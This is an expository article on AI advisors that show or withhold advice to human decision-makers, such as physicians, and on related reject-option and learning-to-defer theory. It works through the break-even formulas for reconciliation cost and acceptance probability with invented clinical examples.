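# Rule-based AI advice that abstains or defers, and the cost of disagreement

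## What it means for a model to advise, abstain or defer

In rule-based AI advice, a model recommends a decision using short if-then rules, and a person makes the final choice. This kind of advice suits yes-or-no questions that experts answer repeatedly, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether to grant a loan, or whether an employee is about to leave. Some of these models abstain when advice is unlikely to help, which means they show no recommendation and the person decides alone.

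The more common kind of advisor is the task-only advisor, which developers train to be as accurate as possible by itself and let advise on every case. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, proposed instead giving advice only when it is likely to benefit the user. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, applied selective advice to rules with TeamRules, an algorithm that fits a rule set to one particular person. The same authors followed with a revised version in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024). In both of their papers, the experts who received the advice were simulated.

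### From first judgment to final decision

A physician examines a patient and records a first diagnosis of heart disease or no heart disease, sometimes with a confidence rating. The software then compares the patient's record with its rules. If a rule matches and advice seems likely to help, the screen shows a recommendation and the rule behind it. Otherwise, it shows no recommendation. The physician makes the final decision by keeping or changing the first diagnosis.

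Psychologists who study advice call this order of events a judge-advisor system. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment in which human participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Each participant chose an option, saw either advice or the message "No advice available," and then confirmed or changed the choice. Wolczynski and colleagues also give an example from hospitals, ClearRead Xray, which offers radiologists diagnostic advice after they have interpreted the image themselves. Hundreds of institutions in 13 countries use it.

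The person's first judgment matters because advice that differs from it counts as a contradiction, and only a contradiction can change the diagnosis.

### A small rule set and three patients

A rule is a conjunction of conditions on the features of a case, and it covers a patient when every condition holds. A rule set is an unordered collection of rules, and it covers a patient when at least one of them matches. Positive rules recommend the decision 1 ("yes") and negative rules the decision 0 ("no"). The word coverage refers to the cases that at least one rule matches, or to their share of all cases. The following rule set is invented and has no medical standing:

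- **Rule A (positive):** age over 55 and chest pain during exercise → heart disease
- **Rule B (positive):** resting blood pressure above 150 and at least two narrowed heart vessels → heart disease
- **Rule C (negative):** age under 45 and a normal exercise electrocardiogram → no heart disease

A 62-year-old man has chest pain that appears on the treadmill. The physician attributes it to a strained muscle and records "no heart disease." Rule A matches, so the available advice is "heart disease," which contradicts the physician's diagnosis. If the software shows this advice, the physician has to work out whether a strained muscle still explains the pain.

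The next patient is a 38-year-old woman with healthy vessels and a normal exercise electrocardiogram. Rule C matches and recommends "no heart disease," which the physician had already concluded. In the TeamRules accounting, this agreement has the same effect as giving no advice, because the decision does not change and there is no disagreement to resolve. This is a simplification, since a real physician may feel more confident after seeing matching advice and may spend a moment reading it. If the physician had first diagnosed heart disease, the same rule would have contradicted that diagnosis.

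No rule covers a 50-year-old man with healthy vessels and no pain during exercise. He is too young for Rule A and too old for Rule C, and Rule B does not apply. The first diagnosis therefore stands, whether or not it is correct.

Rules can also conflict. A 40-year-old with a normal exercise electrocardiogram, high blood pressure and two narrowed vessels matches both Rule B and Rule C. TeamRules applies positive rules first, so it would recommend "heart disease." This method comes from the Hybrid Rule Sets in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2018). Wang's model involves no human and passes cases that no rule covers to a second, opaque model. TeamRules passes them to a person instead.

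### Who makes the final decision

Two older arrangements closely resemble selective advice because in both a model sometimes gives no answer, but they differ in who decides.

A model with a reject option either makes a prediction or rejects the case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces the idea to work from 1970 and describes two grounds for rejection, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if it falls in a region of the data where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because patients with identical records have different outcomes. A case is novel if it is too unlike anything in the training data. The model's prediction is the decision unless it rejects the case, and then someone else, often a human expert, has to decide.

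The standard way to train such a model puts a fixed price on every rejection, however good or bad that expert may be. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected to exactly this and proposed learning to defer. Write s = 1 when the model passes a case on and s = 0 when it decides. The two losses for a single case are then:

- rejecting: (1 − s) × model's error + s × fixed price
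- deferring: (1 − s) × model's error + s × person's error

A deferring model therefore decides some cases and hands the rest to a person to decide. Madras and colleagues proved that the objectives for rejecting and deferring are equivalent if the person's expected error is the same on every case and the penalty for rejecting a case is set suitably. In practice, the person's expected error is rarely the same on every case. In their example, a melanoma detector does badly on tumors without pigment. A rejecting model would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, it is better for the model to predict despite its uncertainty.

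In an advisory arrangement, the person decides every case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferral, which allocates authority over the decision, from selective disclosure (its term for choosing when to show support), which allocates only information. If the detector in the melanoma case could only advise, its better reading of an unpigmented tumor would help only when the doctor accepted it, and a doctor who is poor at spotting these tumors may still feel certain. The designer of an advisor therefore has to consider the acceptance probability, the chance that a given person follows a given piece of advice that contradicts their own judgment. The designer of a deferring model doesn't have to, because the model's decision stands without anyone's consent.

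The literature does not use "abstain" and "defer" consistently. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) groups both rejecting and deferring under "learning to abstain." *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "defer option" to mean that the machine refrains from advising for a while. Most cases can be classified by whether the model could have made the decision itself. If it could, handing the case to a person is deferral. If the model's role is only to advise, giving no advice is abstention.

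### Why an advisor stays silent

The 50-year-old in the example received no advice because no rule covered him. This reason for giving no advice depends only on the patient's record, so it would apply to any physician using this rule set.

A model may also withhold a matching rule because the person is probably right. Suppose Rule A is correct for 80 percent of the patients it covers, and this physician, who has seen many strained muscles, is correct for 95 percent of them. Showing the rule would then cause more trouble than it prevented. Giacchetta and colleagues describe a system by Noti and Chen that uses this comparison in pretrial risk assessment. It shows an algorithm's risk score only when it predicts that the score will be more accurate than the person's initial estimate.

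The remaining reason to withhold advice is that the person would probably not follow it. The TeamRules papers call a person's tendency to accept or reject advice that contradicts their judgment "algorithm discretion behavior," and estimate it partly from the person's stated confidence in their initial judgment. In the 2022 version, Wolczynski and colleagues withhold a recommendation when its estimated probability of acceptance is below one half. The 2024 version drops that cutoff and compares the expected loss with and without the advice. Under either version, a physician who is wrong about the 62-year-old but very sure of the diagnosis may receive no advice. This avoids a disagreement that probably wouldn't change the physician's mind, but it leaves a likely error unflagged.

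These cases of withheld advice can look identical to a physician. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues separate the abstention policy, which determines when the system withholds advice, from the abstention regime, which is what users are told about the policy and what they then experience. Their experiment deliberately gave participants in the abstention group an explanation that differed from the policy. Participants read that the AI would make recommendations when its input was judged beneficial, but the software withheld advice on two decisions picked at random. They had only the explanation to rely on. A physician using TeamRules would be in a similar position, because the rules can explain a recommendation but not its absence. The choice to show a matching rule also depends on separate statistical estimates of the patient's condition and the physician's likely response, and neither estimate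 appears in the rule.

### Why a contradiction needs a readable reason

A physician who has just recorded "no heart disease" and then sees "heart disease" on the screen must find out which is wrong. If the software gives only a recommendation, the physician has little to go on beyond a general trust in the software. Rule A gives two conditions to check. Perhaps the pain did not come on during exercise and a nurse ticked the wrong box. Perhaps the patient mentioned lifting a piano the day before, which is not in the record. In the 2022 paper, Wolczynski and colleagues add two practical reasons for giving advice as rules. Experts may have to justify a decision that departs from their first judgment, and they can edit a rule they know is faulty.

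A well-known case from pneumonia care shows an expert check of this kind. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how researchers trained several models on the same patient data. A rule-based model was less accurate than the neural network, but it produced a rule that anyone could read: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors they consulted thought the pattern was probably real, because asthma is a serious risk factor and these patients had probably gone straight into the hospital. Advice to treat them as low-risk would have taken away the care that kept their death rate down. The neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

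American regulation also gives developers a reason to make advice readable. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out four criteria that software for health professionals must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. One is that the software is meant to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. But software that analyzes medical images or electrocardiogram waveforms remains a device, however clear the basis for its recommendations is.

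None of this guarantees that a busy physician will actually check the rule, or will judge it correctly. And checking takes time.

### Corrections and their cost

An advisor can correct an error only by contradicting the person who made it. But every contradiction takes time and effort to settle, even if it is mistaken or the person rejects it. Wolczynski and colleagues draw this point from field research on radiologists, and warn that experts who face too many disputes may start to ignore the advice. They call the burden of each contradiction the reconciliation cost, α (alpha), and measure it in units of one wrong decision. If α is 0.1, ten contradictions count as much as one wrong diagnosis.

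Suppose a physician working alone misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients, a loss of 0.20 per patient. An advisor contradicts the physician 30 times. Some contradictions correct errors, some introduce new ones, and some change nothing, and the team ends with 14 wrong diagnoses. The team decision loss, which counts only wrong final decisions, is therefore 0.14. With α at 0.1, the 30 contradictions add 0.03, for a total team loss of 0.17. The advisor's added value is the loss of the physician working alone minus the total team loss, or 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03, compared with zero for an advisor that never showed advice.

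In a busier clinic, α might be 0.25. The contradictions then add 0.075 per patient, bringing the total team loss to 0.215. The advice still prevents six wrong diagnoses on balance, but its added value is now −0.015, so by this measure the physician would do better alone.

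## When advice that contradicts a person is worth its cost

An added value of 0.03 or −0.015 describes a whole clinic, in which some contradictions help and others do harm. The advisor has to decide about each patient before anyone knows the correct diagnosis or how the physician will respond. It can therefore compare only expected losses, which are averages of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

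### The expected loss of one recommendation

In the 2024 version of their work, Wolczynski and colleagues write the expected team loss for a single case as:

p × (loss if the person follows the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss if the person's own judgment stands) + α (only if the two differ)

Here p is the acceptance probability. Withholding the advice, or showing advice that agrees, leaves only the loss from the physician's own judgment.

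### The break-even point

Assume for now that every wrong decision costs 1, and let q be the chance that the contradicting advice is right. In a yes-or-no decision exactly one of the two opinions is right, so the physician's judgment is right with probability 1 − q. The expected losses are:

- withholding the advice: q
- showing the advice: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + α

The loss from showing simplifies to q − p(2q − 1) + α. Showing the advice therefore lowers the expected loss only if

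p(2q − 1) > α

The left side is the chance of correcting an error, pq, minus the chance of introducing one, p(1 − q). Advice that the physician rejects doesn't change the diagnosis but still costs α.

The following table applies this to 100 contradictions of each kind, with α at 0.1.

| Chance advice is right (q) | Acceptance probability (p) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Reconciliation cost, in errors | Net gain per contradiction |
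|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 38 | 2 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 33 | 27 | 10 | −0.04 |

The physician accepts the most valuable advice least often. Advice that is right 55 percent of the time introduces almost as many errors as it corrects. Over 100 disagreements it removes six errors on balance, which is too few to justify the disagreements.

If α were zero, the choice would depend only on q, and any advice more likely right than wrong would be worth showing, however rarely the physician followed it. In a single decision, then, the acceptance probability affects the choice only because disagreement has a cost. In a chain of decisions, such as the successive treatments of one patient, it matters even without that cost. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) modeled a person who follows an algorithm's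 plan with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps to usual practice. They proved that even rare departures from the plan can make the results arbitrarily worse than either the full plan or usual practice. This can happen, for example, when the first step of a plan helps only if the person also takes the second.

The probability q is easy to overestimate because it applies only to patients on whom the advice and the physician disagree. Say Rule A advises "heart disease" for 1,000 patients and 800 of them have it, so the advice is right 80 percent of the time. A physician who correctly diagnoses 95 percent of both the sick and the healthy will record "no heart disease" for 40 sick patients and 190 healthy ones. Rule A contradicts the physician on all 230 and is right about 40, so q is about 0.17. TeamRules can make this mistake because the 2024 version estimates the chance of disease with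 a separate classifier that uses only the patient's features, not the physician's diagnosis. Training partly offsets this, because a rule that often contradicts a correct physician raises the training loss.

The formula also uses the same p whether the advice is right or wrong. Of the 100 contradictions with q at 0.55, 55 are right and 45 are wrong. A physician who accepts 60 of them but can't tell good advice from bad follows 33 right ones and 27 wrong ones. A more discerning physician might also accept 60, but follow 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, which would change a loss of 0.04 per contradiction into a net gain of 0.20. Readable rules could increase the net gain in this way if they help people tell good advice from bad.

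### Why a fixed acceptance cutoff fails

Wolczynski and colleagues used an acceptance cutoff of 0.5 in the 2022 version of TeamRules. That cutoff would withhold the advice in the table that is right 95 percent of the time and show the advice that is right 55 percent of the time. Training takes α into account, so a rule that weak might never enter the rule set, but the check on the individual patient uses only p.

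Rearranging the inequality shows that advice breaks even when the probability of acceptance is α/(2q − 1), where q is the probability that the advice is right. With α at 0.1, this break-even probability is 0.11 when q is 0.95 and 0.17 when q is 0.8. It reaches 0.5 only when q falls to 0.6. When q is 0.55, it is 1, so the advice can at best break even, and only if the physician accepts every recommendation.

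A cutoff of 0.5 is also high compared with how often people accept advice from real software. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71 percent of the recommendations from a data-driven tool. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, found an average acceptance rate of 34 percent. An advisor with a 0.5 cutoff would give either group little advice, even if its advice were excellent.

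Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a threshold for Copilot that varies with the suggestion. Their unit is the programmer's time, and a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance exceeds

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 6 seconds, there is no wait, and an accepted suggestion takes 10 seconds to edit, compared with 40 seconds of writing without it. Accepting the suggestion saves 30 seconds, so the threshold is 6/30, or 0.2. Like the advice formula, this divides the time spent considering a suggestion by the time saved by accepting it.

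The times were hard to predict. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13 percent of its variation, so they compared the acceptance probability with a constant instead. They note that this is safe if the constant lies below every break-even value, because the software then hides only suggestions that would have wasted time. For yes-or-no advice with equal error costs and α at 0.1, a safe constant would be 0.1, the break-even value for advice that is certain to be right. This cutoff would let through all the worthwhile advice, but also plenty that isn't worth giving.

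Acceptance can also change from one moment to the next. In *Reading Between the Lines*, programmers accepted 98 percent of suggestions when they were putting off thinking about the code, and 12 percent when they were thinking about new code to write. If those rates applied to advice with q at 0.8 and α at 0.1, the first would give a net gain of 0.49 and the second a net loss of 0.03. The software usually can't observe what the person is thinking about. When Mozannar and colleagues gave a model the programmers' own labels of what they had been doing, its accuracy in predicting acceptance rose from 62 to 84 percent.

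Acceptance is not a goal in itself. In the inequality, p multiplies 2q − 1, which is negative when advice is more likely wrong than right, so wording such advice more persuasively would add errors. Mozannar and colleagues similarly found that using acceptance as the reward for choosing which suggestions to display could lower the quality of the suggestions.

### When one error costs more than the other

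A missed heart disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F. Suppose the physician has recorded "no heart disease" and the advice is "heart disease," with q again the chance that the advice is right. Withholding it has an expected loss of qM. If the physician follows it, the expected loss is (1 − q)F. The advice is therefore worth showing if

p[qM − (1 − q)F] > α

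For advice of "no heart disease" that contradicts a diagnosis of heart disease, M and F change places:

p[qF − (1 − q)M] > α

If a miss and a false alarm each cost 1, both inequalities reduce to p(2q − 1) > α. If a miss costs 3 and a false alarm still costs 1, they become p(4q − 1) > α for advice of "heart disease" and p(4q − 3) > α for advice of "no heart disease."

When p is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a warning of heart disease that is right 40 percent of the time has a net gain of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2. This equals the net gain from advice that is right 80 percent of the time when both kinds of error carry the same loss. Out of 100 such warnings, the physician follows 50, which prevents 20 misses and avoids 60 units of loss but causes 30 false alarms and adds 30 units. The disagreements add another 10. The team makes ten more errors than the physician would have made alone, but its total loss is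 still lower. Reassuring advice has to be right much more often to produce a gain. At the same p and α, a recommendation of "no heart disease" that is right 80 percent of the time only breaks even.

Wolczynski and colleagues simulated an expert in a setting where a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm and disagreement carried no penalty. When TeamRules contradicted the expert, nearly always to warn of disease, it was right only 35 percent of the time. The expert made 17.6 percent more errors than without advice, but the average loss per patient fell by the equivalent of 0.122 false alarms. Whether a hospital would welcome that result depends on the three-to-one ratio, which someone has to choose before training begins. The unit of α also has to be chosen carefully. If α is a tenth of a false alarm, ten contradictions count as much as one false alarm, and thirty count as much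 as one miss.

### Weighting training cases by acceptance

The expected loss also guides training. A short rule set can't be right about every patient, so the developer has to decide where its accuracy matters most. In the 2022 paper, Wolczynski and colleagues argue for weighting each training case by the chance that the person will accept a contradiction there. Their argument starts from the loss of the final decision, before reconciliation costs:

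p × (loss from the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss from the person's own judgment)

They then drop the term for rejected advice, reasoning that it does not vary with the choice of model. This leaves p × (loss from the advice), the ordinary training loss weighted by acceptance. In cases where the person accepts the advice, a model that minimizes this weighted loss will do at least as well as one trained only for accuracy.

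Dropping the term is valid if p depends only on the case and the person. The 2022 paper assumes this, treating acceptance as dependent on the person's confidence in their own judgment and not on the advisor's confidence or explanation. Every candidate model then has the same loss from rejected advice, so removing that loss doesn't change which model is best. It does change the size of the total loss, so the shortened expression can rank models but can't measure the team's performance. If a physician is wrong, the advice is right, and p is 0.5, then the expected decision loss is 0.5, but the shortened expression gives zero.

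In the 2024 version, p also depends on the confidence displayed with the advice. TeamRules uses the rule's precision as this confidence, which is the share of the training cases the rule covers for which its recommendation is correct. A different rule can therefore change the acceptance probability for the same patient, so the term for rejected advice is no longer constant.

In a hypothetical example, two candidate rules contradict the physician on the same 100 patients, and each is right about 90 of them. Their accuracy differs on other patients, so the screen shows 95 percent confidence for one rule and 65 percent for the other. The physician accepts 80 of the high-confidence recommendations and 20 of the low-confidence ones, and is no more likely to accept a correct recommendation than a wrong one.

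| Displayed confidence | Errors from accepted advice | Errors after rejected advice | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 65 percent | 2 | 72 | 74 |

The shortened loss counts only the errors from accepted advice, so the low-confidence rule scores better, with a loss of 2 against 8, even though it leaves 48 more patients with a wrong diagnosis. A rule that the physician always rejects would score best of all, with a loss of zero. The 2024 formula avoids this by keeping both terms.

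There is field evidence that people's acceptance of advice depends on the advice itself. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders where workers were more than 50 percent likely to overrule it. Workers departed from the recommendations 19.3 percent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The researchers used the same probability as the 2022 cutoff, but they used it to identify advice that needed revising and did not withhold any.

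### Alpha as a price and as a dial

So far α has stood for a real tradeoff between physicians' time and diagnostic errors. To set it, a hospital could estimate how long a contradiction takes to settle and divide that by the physician time it would give up to avoid one wrong diagnosis. If a contradiction takes three minutes and the hospital would give up thirty to prevent an error, α is 0.1. Hospitals rarely have the second figure, and researchers' measurements of the time taken vary widely.

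The 2022 paper also uses α as an adjustable setting. A developer trains one rule set with α at 0, another at 0.1, and so on, then counts the wrong decisions and contradictions each one produces. Plotting one count against the other gives a curve, and the hospital picks a point on it without ever stating the cost of a disagreement. Wolczynski and colleagues drew such curves for simulated experts.

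Chen and colleagues connect the two uses mathematically. Their model subtracts a penalty, β, for every piece of advice in a sequence of decisions. Because people may not know what penalty to choose, the researchers offer an alternative in which the user asks for advice at most D times. The penalty is then the dual variable of this limit, roughly the reward that one more piece of advice would bring. They also prove a version of the break-even rule that applies to sequences. Whenever the best policy under the penalty gives advice, following that policy from then on is worth at least β more, before penalties, than leaving the person alone until the end.

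Suppose a rule set minimizes errors + α × contradictions. No other rule set can have fewer errors and no more contradictions, because its total would be lower. So each value of α gives a rule set with the fewest errors possible under some limit on contradictions.

The reverse does not always hold. Consider three rule sets tested on the same 100 patients:

- **Silent:** 20 errors, no contradictions
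- **Moderate:** 17 errors, 15 contradictions
- **Active:** 12 errors, 30 contradictions

If the hospital allows at most 20 contradictions, Moderate is the best of the three, but no value of α will select it. Moderate beats Silent only if α is below 0.2, and it beats Active only if α is above 0.33. As α rises past 0.27, the advisor switches directly from Active to Silent. A hospital with a firm limit should therefore search directly for rule sets within that limit, as well as trying different values of α.

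How a researcher interprets α also determines what a result means. Total team loss and added value add disagreements to errors, so they make sense only if α is a real cost of disagreement. If α is just a setting that controls how often the advisor contradicts people, it is fairer to compare two advisors that make the same number of contradictions and see which leaves fewer errors.

### What the formula leaves out

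The formula has no penalty for reading advice that agrees with the physician, whereas the penalty in the model by Chen and colleagues applies to all advice. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) assume that the penalty comes later, when redundant advice has made people less attentive. In their simulation, each unneeded recommendation cuts a person's chance of following the next one by 30 percent, so three in a row reduce it from 100 to 34 percent. Over 100 simulated decisions, the share of correct answers was 77 percent with no advice, 85 percent with constant advice, and 91 percent with a policy that reserved advice for unfamiliar situations. Steyvers and Mayer assumed that the advice was never wrong, and they did not test the model on people.

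A single α also assigns every disagreement the same cost. A physician can check a patient's age in a second but may need to call a colleague to resolve doubts about a scan. Suppose half of all contradictions cost 0.02 and the other half 0.18, for an average of 0.1. The advice with q at 0.55 and p at 0.6, which loses 0.04 at the average cost, would gain 0.04 in the low-cost cases. An advisor that could identify those cases would show the advice in them and withhold it in the others.

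The formula takes each patient separately, so it doesn't account for fatigue. The personal finance experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues suggests that this omission matters for real people. Participants who rated their own financial skill highly accepted 53 percent of later recommendations if the AI had sometimes abstained, and 38 percent if it had always advised. All the advice was sound, so bad recommendations can't explain the gap. The other participants accepted 68 percent if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73 percent if it had always advised, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

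If, for example, each contradiction lowered p by 0.02 for the next ten, all with q at 0.8, the lost benefit would be 10 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.12 of an error. That is more than the α of 0.1 for the contradiction itself. A developer could raise α to cover this loss, but the right amount would differ from person to person, and for some people abstaining, rather than contradicting, might lower acceptance.

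Disagreement can also have benefits that the formula leaves out. The formula includes only two responses, accepting the advice or keeping the first diagnosis, and counts every rejection only as a cost. But a physician who rejects a warning may still order another test, find a mistake in the patient's record, or notice that a rule is faulty and have it corrected for later patients. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation, a person who ignores good advice and then makes a mistake becomes more likely to follow the next recommendation. This benefit depends on the person finding out about the mistake, and physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

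## What theory says about advising compared with handing cases over

The break-even formula applies to a model that can only advise. Older theory deals with models that make decisions themselves, and it began with the simpler problem of when a model is too unsure to decide.

### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow gave the standard answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let η be the probability of heart disease given the patient's record, and let c be the price of a rejection, in units of one wrong decision. In the yes-or-no version set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model should:

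- decide "yes" if η > 1 − c
- decide "no" if η < c
- reject the case if c ≤ η ≤ 1 − c

If a wrong decision has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c, the expected penalty of a decision is the chance that it is wrong. The model should therefore reject a case when its chance of error is at least c. If c is 0.2, it rejects every case in which the patient's probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.8.

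*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that lowering c produces more rejections and fewer errors, but with diminishing returns. The first rejections remove cases where the model would do little better than chance, while later ones remove cases it would mostly have got right.

Chow assumed that the model's value of η is exact. Real models only estimate η, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

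### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Learning to defer, as Madras and colleagues proposed it, replaces Chow's fixed price with the person's actual error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train such a model from samples of an expert's decisions. Write x for the patient's record, y for the true diagnosis and h for the person's diagnosis. The best rule, in the notation of Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, is to defer if

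P(h = y | x) > max P(y | x)

The left side is the person's chance of being right about patients with this record. The right side is the probability of the most likely diagnosis, which is the chance that an ideal model is right.

No one who has only the record x can outperform an ideal model. Deferring to a person can therefore help only if the real model falls short of the ideal or the person knows something that is not in the record, such as what the patient said in the examination room.

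A developer can't easily train a model directly on this objective, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss and proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, minimizing the smooth loss leads to the best rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that researchers later found a problem when the developer does restrict the form of the model. Training can then miss a perfect combination of model and person even when the restricted form allows one. Researchers solved this problem for a single expert in 2024, and Mao and colleagues extended the result to several experts.

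### One patient under three arrangements

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with identical records, 70 have heart disease. The model's best diagnosis for all of them is "heart disease," which is right 70 percent of the time. The physician correctly diagnoses 60 percent of the sick patients and 60 percent of the healthy ones, and so records "no heart disease" for 28 sick patients and 18 healthy ones.

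| Arrangement | Who decides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reject, with c at 0.2 | Physician, for all 100 | 40 |
| Defer | Model, for all 100 | 30 |
| Advise, with acceptance probability 0.3 | Physician, after 46 contradictions | 37 |
| Advise, with acceptance probability 0.7 | Physician, after 46 contradictions | 33 |

The rejecting model abstains on every case because 0.7 is below its threshold of 0.8, even though the physician does worse. The deferring model keeps every case because 0.7 is higher than the physician's 0.6. Neither calculation includes the acceptance probability, because no one has to accept the model's output.

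Each of the advisor's 46 contradictions has a reconciliation cost α of 0.1 errors, for a total of 4.6 errors. If the physician accepted all of the advice, it would remove 10 errors, so the advice is worth showing only if the physician accepts more than 46 percent of it. If the acceptance probability is 0.3, the advisor should abstain, even though a deferring model would decide all of these cases itself.

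A short identity connects the two designs. In a yes-or-no decision, cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out, which leaves

P(model right) − P(person right) = P(they disagree) × (2q − 1)

where q is again the chance that the contradicting advice is right. Here the two sides are 0.70 − 0.60 and 0.46 × 0.217, both 0.10. If disagreement were free, an advisor should therefore contradict the person in exactly those groups of cases that a deferring model would keep. A positive α makes the advisor quieter than that.

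### The most accurate model and the best team

So far the model's accuracy has been fixed. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, asked how to train a model when a person will choose between accepting its recommendation and solving the case alone. They gave each outcome a utility, where β is the penalty for an error and λ the effort of solving the case:

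| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The person in this model is rational, trusts the displayed confidence as the true chance that the recommendation is right, and solves every case with the same accuracy a. Such a person accepts a recommendation if its confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

For a perfectly accurate person, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below that confidence, the model's accuracy makes no difference, because the person solves those cases anyway.

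Suppose two models each advise on 100 cases, and their confidence is accurate. Model A is 96 percent sure of 50 cases and 72 percent sure of the other 50, so it is right 84 times. The person accepts the first 50 recommendations, of which 48 are right, and solves the other cases. If a right recommendation counts as 1, a wrong one as −1, and a case the person solves as 0.5, the team's utility is 48 − 2 + 25 = 71. Model B is 90 percent sure of 80 cases and no better than chance on 20, so it is right 82 times. The person accepts 80 recommendations and solves 20 cases, for a team utility of 72 − 8 + 10 = 74. The team does better with the less accurate model because the person has 30 fewer cases to solve. It also makes eight mistakes instead of two, so the result depends on how much the saved effort is worth.

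The argument is sound, but the training method that Bansal and colleagues built on it had mixed results. They tested two types of model on four real datasets, using the rule above to simulate the person. Expected utility, which gives credit according to the model's confidence in the right answer, rose in six of the eight tests, but utility counted from actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight. On a hospital mortality dataset, for example, the linear model's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its counted utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

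Effort also works differently in this model than in TeamRules. Here a person saves work by accepting a recommendation before forming a judgment. A physician who has already recorded a diagnosis has done that work, and advice that contradicts the diagnosis adds more.

### Advice that people follow only sometimes

The person in Bansal's model accepts all recommendations above the threshold and none below it. Theories of imperfect compliance instead assume that a person follows each piece of advice with some probability, and they mostly cover sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment.

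Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a small example of what can go wrong. Going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to another choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and would choose at random at the later step, so working alone earns 0.5. The best plan is to go right twice. If an assistant recommends that plan and the user follows each recommendation with probability p, the expected reward is

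(1 − p)/2 + p²

This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.25 it is about 0.44, so the user would do better without the assistant. The advice leads the user into a situation where a mistake is serious, and often fails to prevent it.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet put this in general form. The behavior that results from advice is a mixture:

actual policy = p × recommended policy + (1 − p) × usual practice

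A policy here is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Their result that departures from a plan can do unlimited harm holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1. For any such p and every amount M, there is a decision problem in which recommending the ideal policy leaves the person at least M worse off than usual practice. The remedy is to choose the recommendation that gives the best mixture. The resulting reward is never below that of usual practice, and it never falls as p rises. When p is close enough to 1, the ideal policy is still the best recommendation.

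These results assume that the designer knows the decision problem, the person's usual practice and p. Knowing a lower limit on compliance can be enough, because the recommendation that is best for a fixed p also gives the best worst-case result when compliance varies unpredictably between p and 1. When unrelated patients arrive one after another, the best recommendation does not depend on p in this model, which has no reconciliation cost.

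Dieckow and Murena prove a similar guarantee. If the assistant knows how the user behaves and how likely they are to accept advice, a user given the best advice for them earns at least as much as they would alone and at most as much as the ideal policy would. For an unknown user, the assistant starts with a range of possible users and updates it after every action. In their simulations, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how likely the user was to accept advice.

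Chen and colleagues ask how much experience an advisor needs to learn these probabilities. In their model, the probability that a person accepts advice can vary with the situation and the advice, but the person's own habits stay fixed. Let H be the number of steps in a task, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and ε the largest shortfall the designer will tolerate relative to the best advice. If only the acceptance probabilities are unknown, their algorithm needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² practice runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. A general-purpose method of the same kind needs H times as many.

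Chen and colleagues prove that higher acceptance can never lower the best achievable reward, because an advisor can always imitate lower acceptance by sometimes saying nothing. The saving comes from this result, which lets the algorithm start by assuming that people accept all advice and lower its estimates of acceptance as they refuse. If the task and the person's habits are also unknown, the number of runs needed grows to about H⁵SA/ε² when S is small and H⁵S²A/ε² when it is large. One round of exploration then provides near-optimal advice for every possible penalty on advising. The algorithms were tested on simulated players of a Flappy Bird game and a driving game, not on people.

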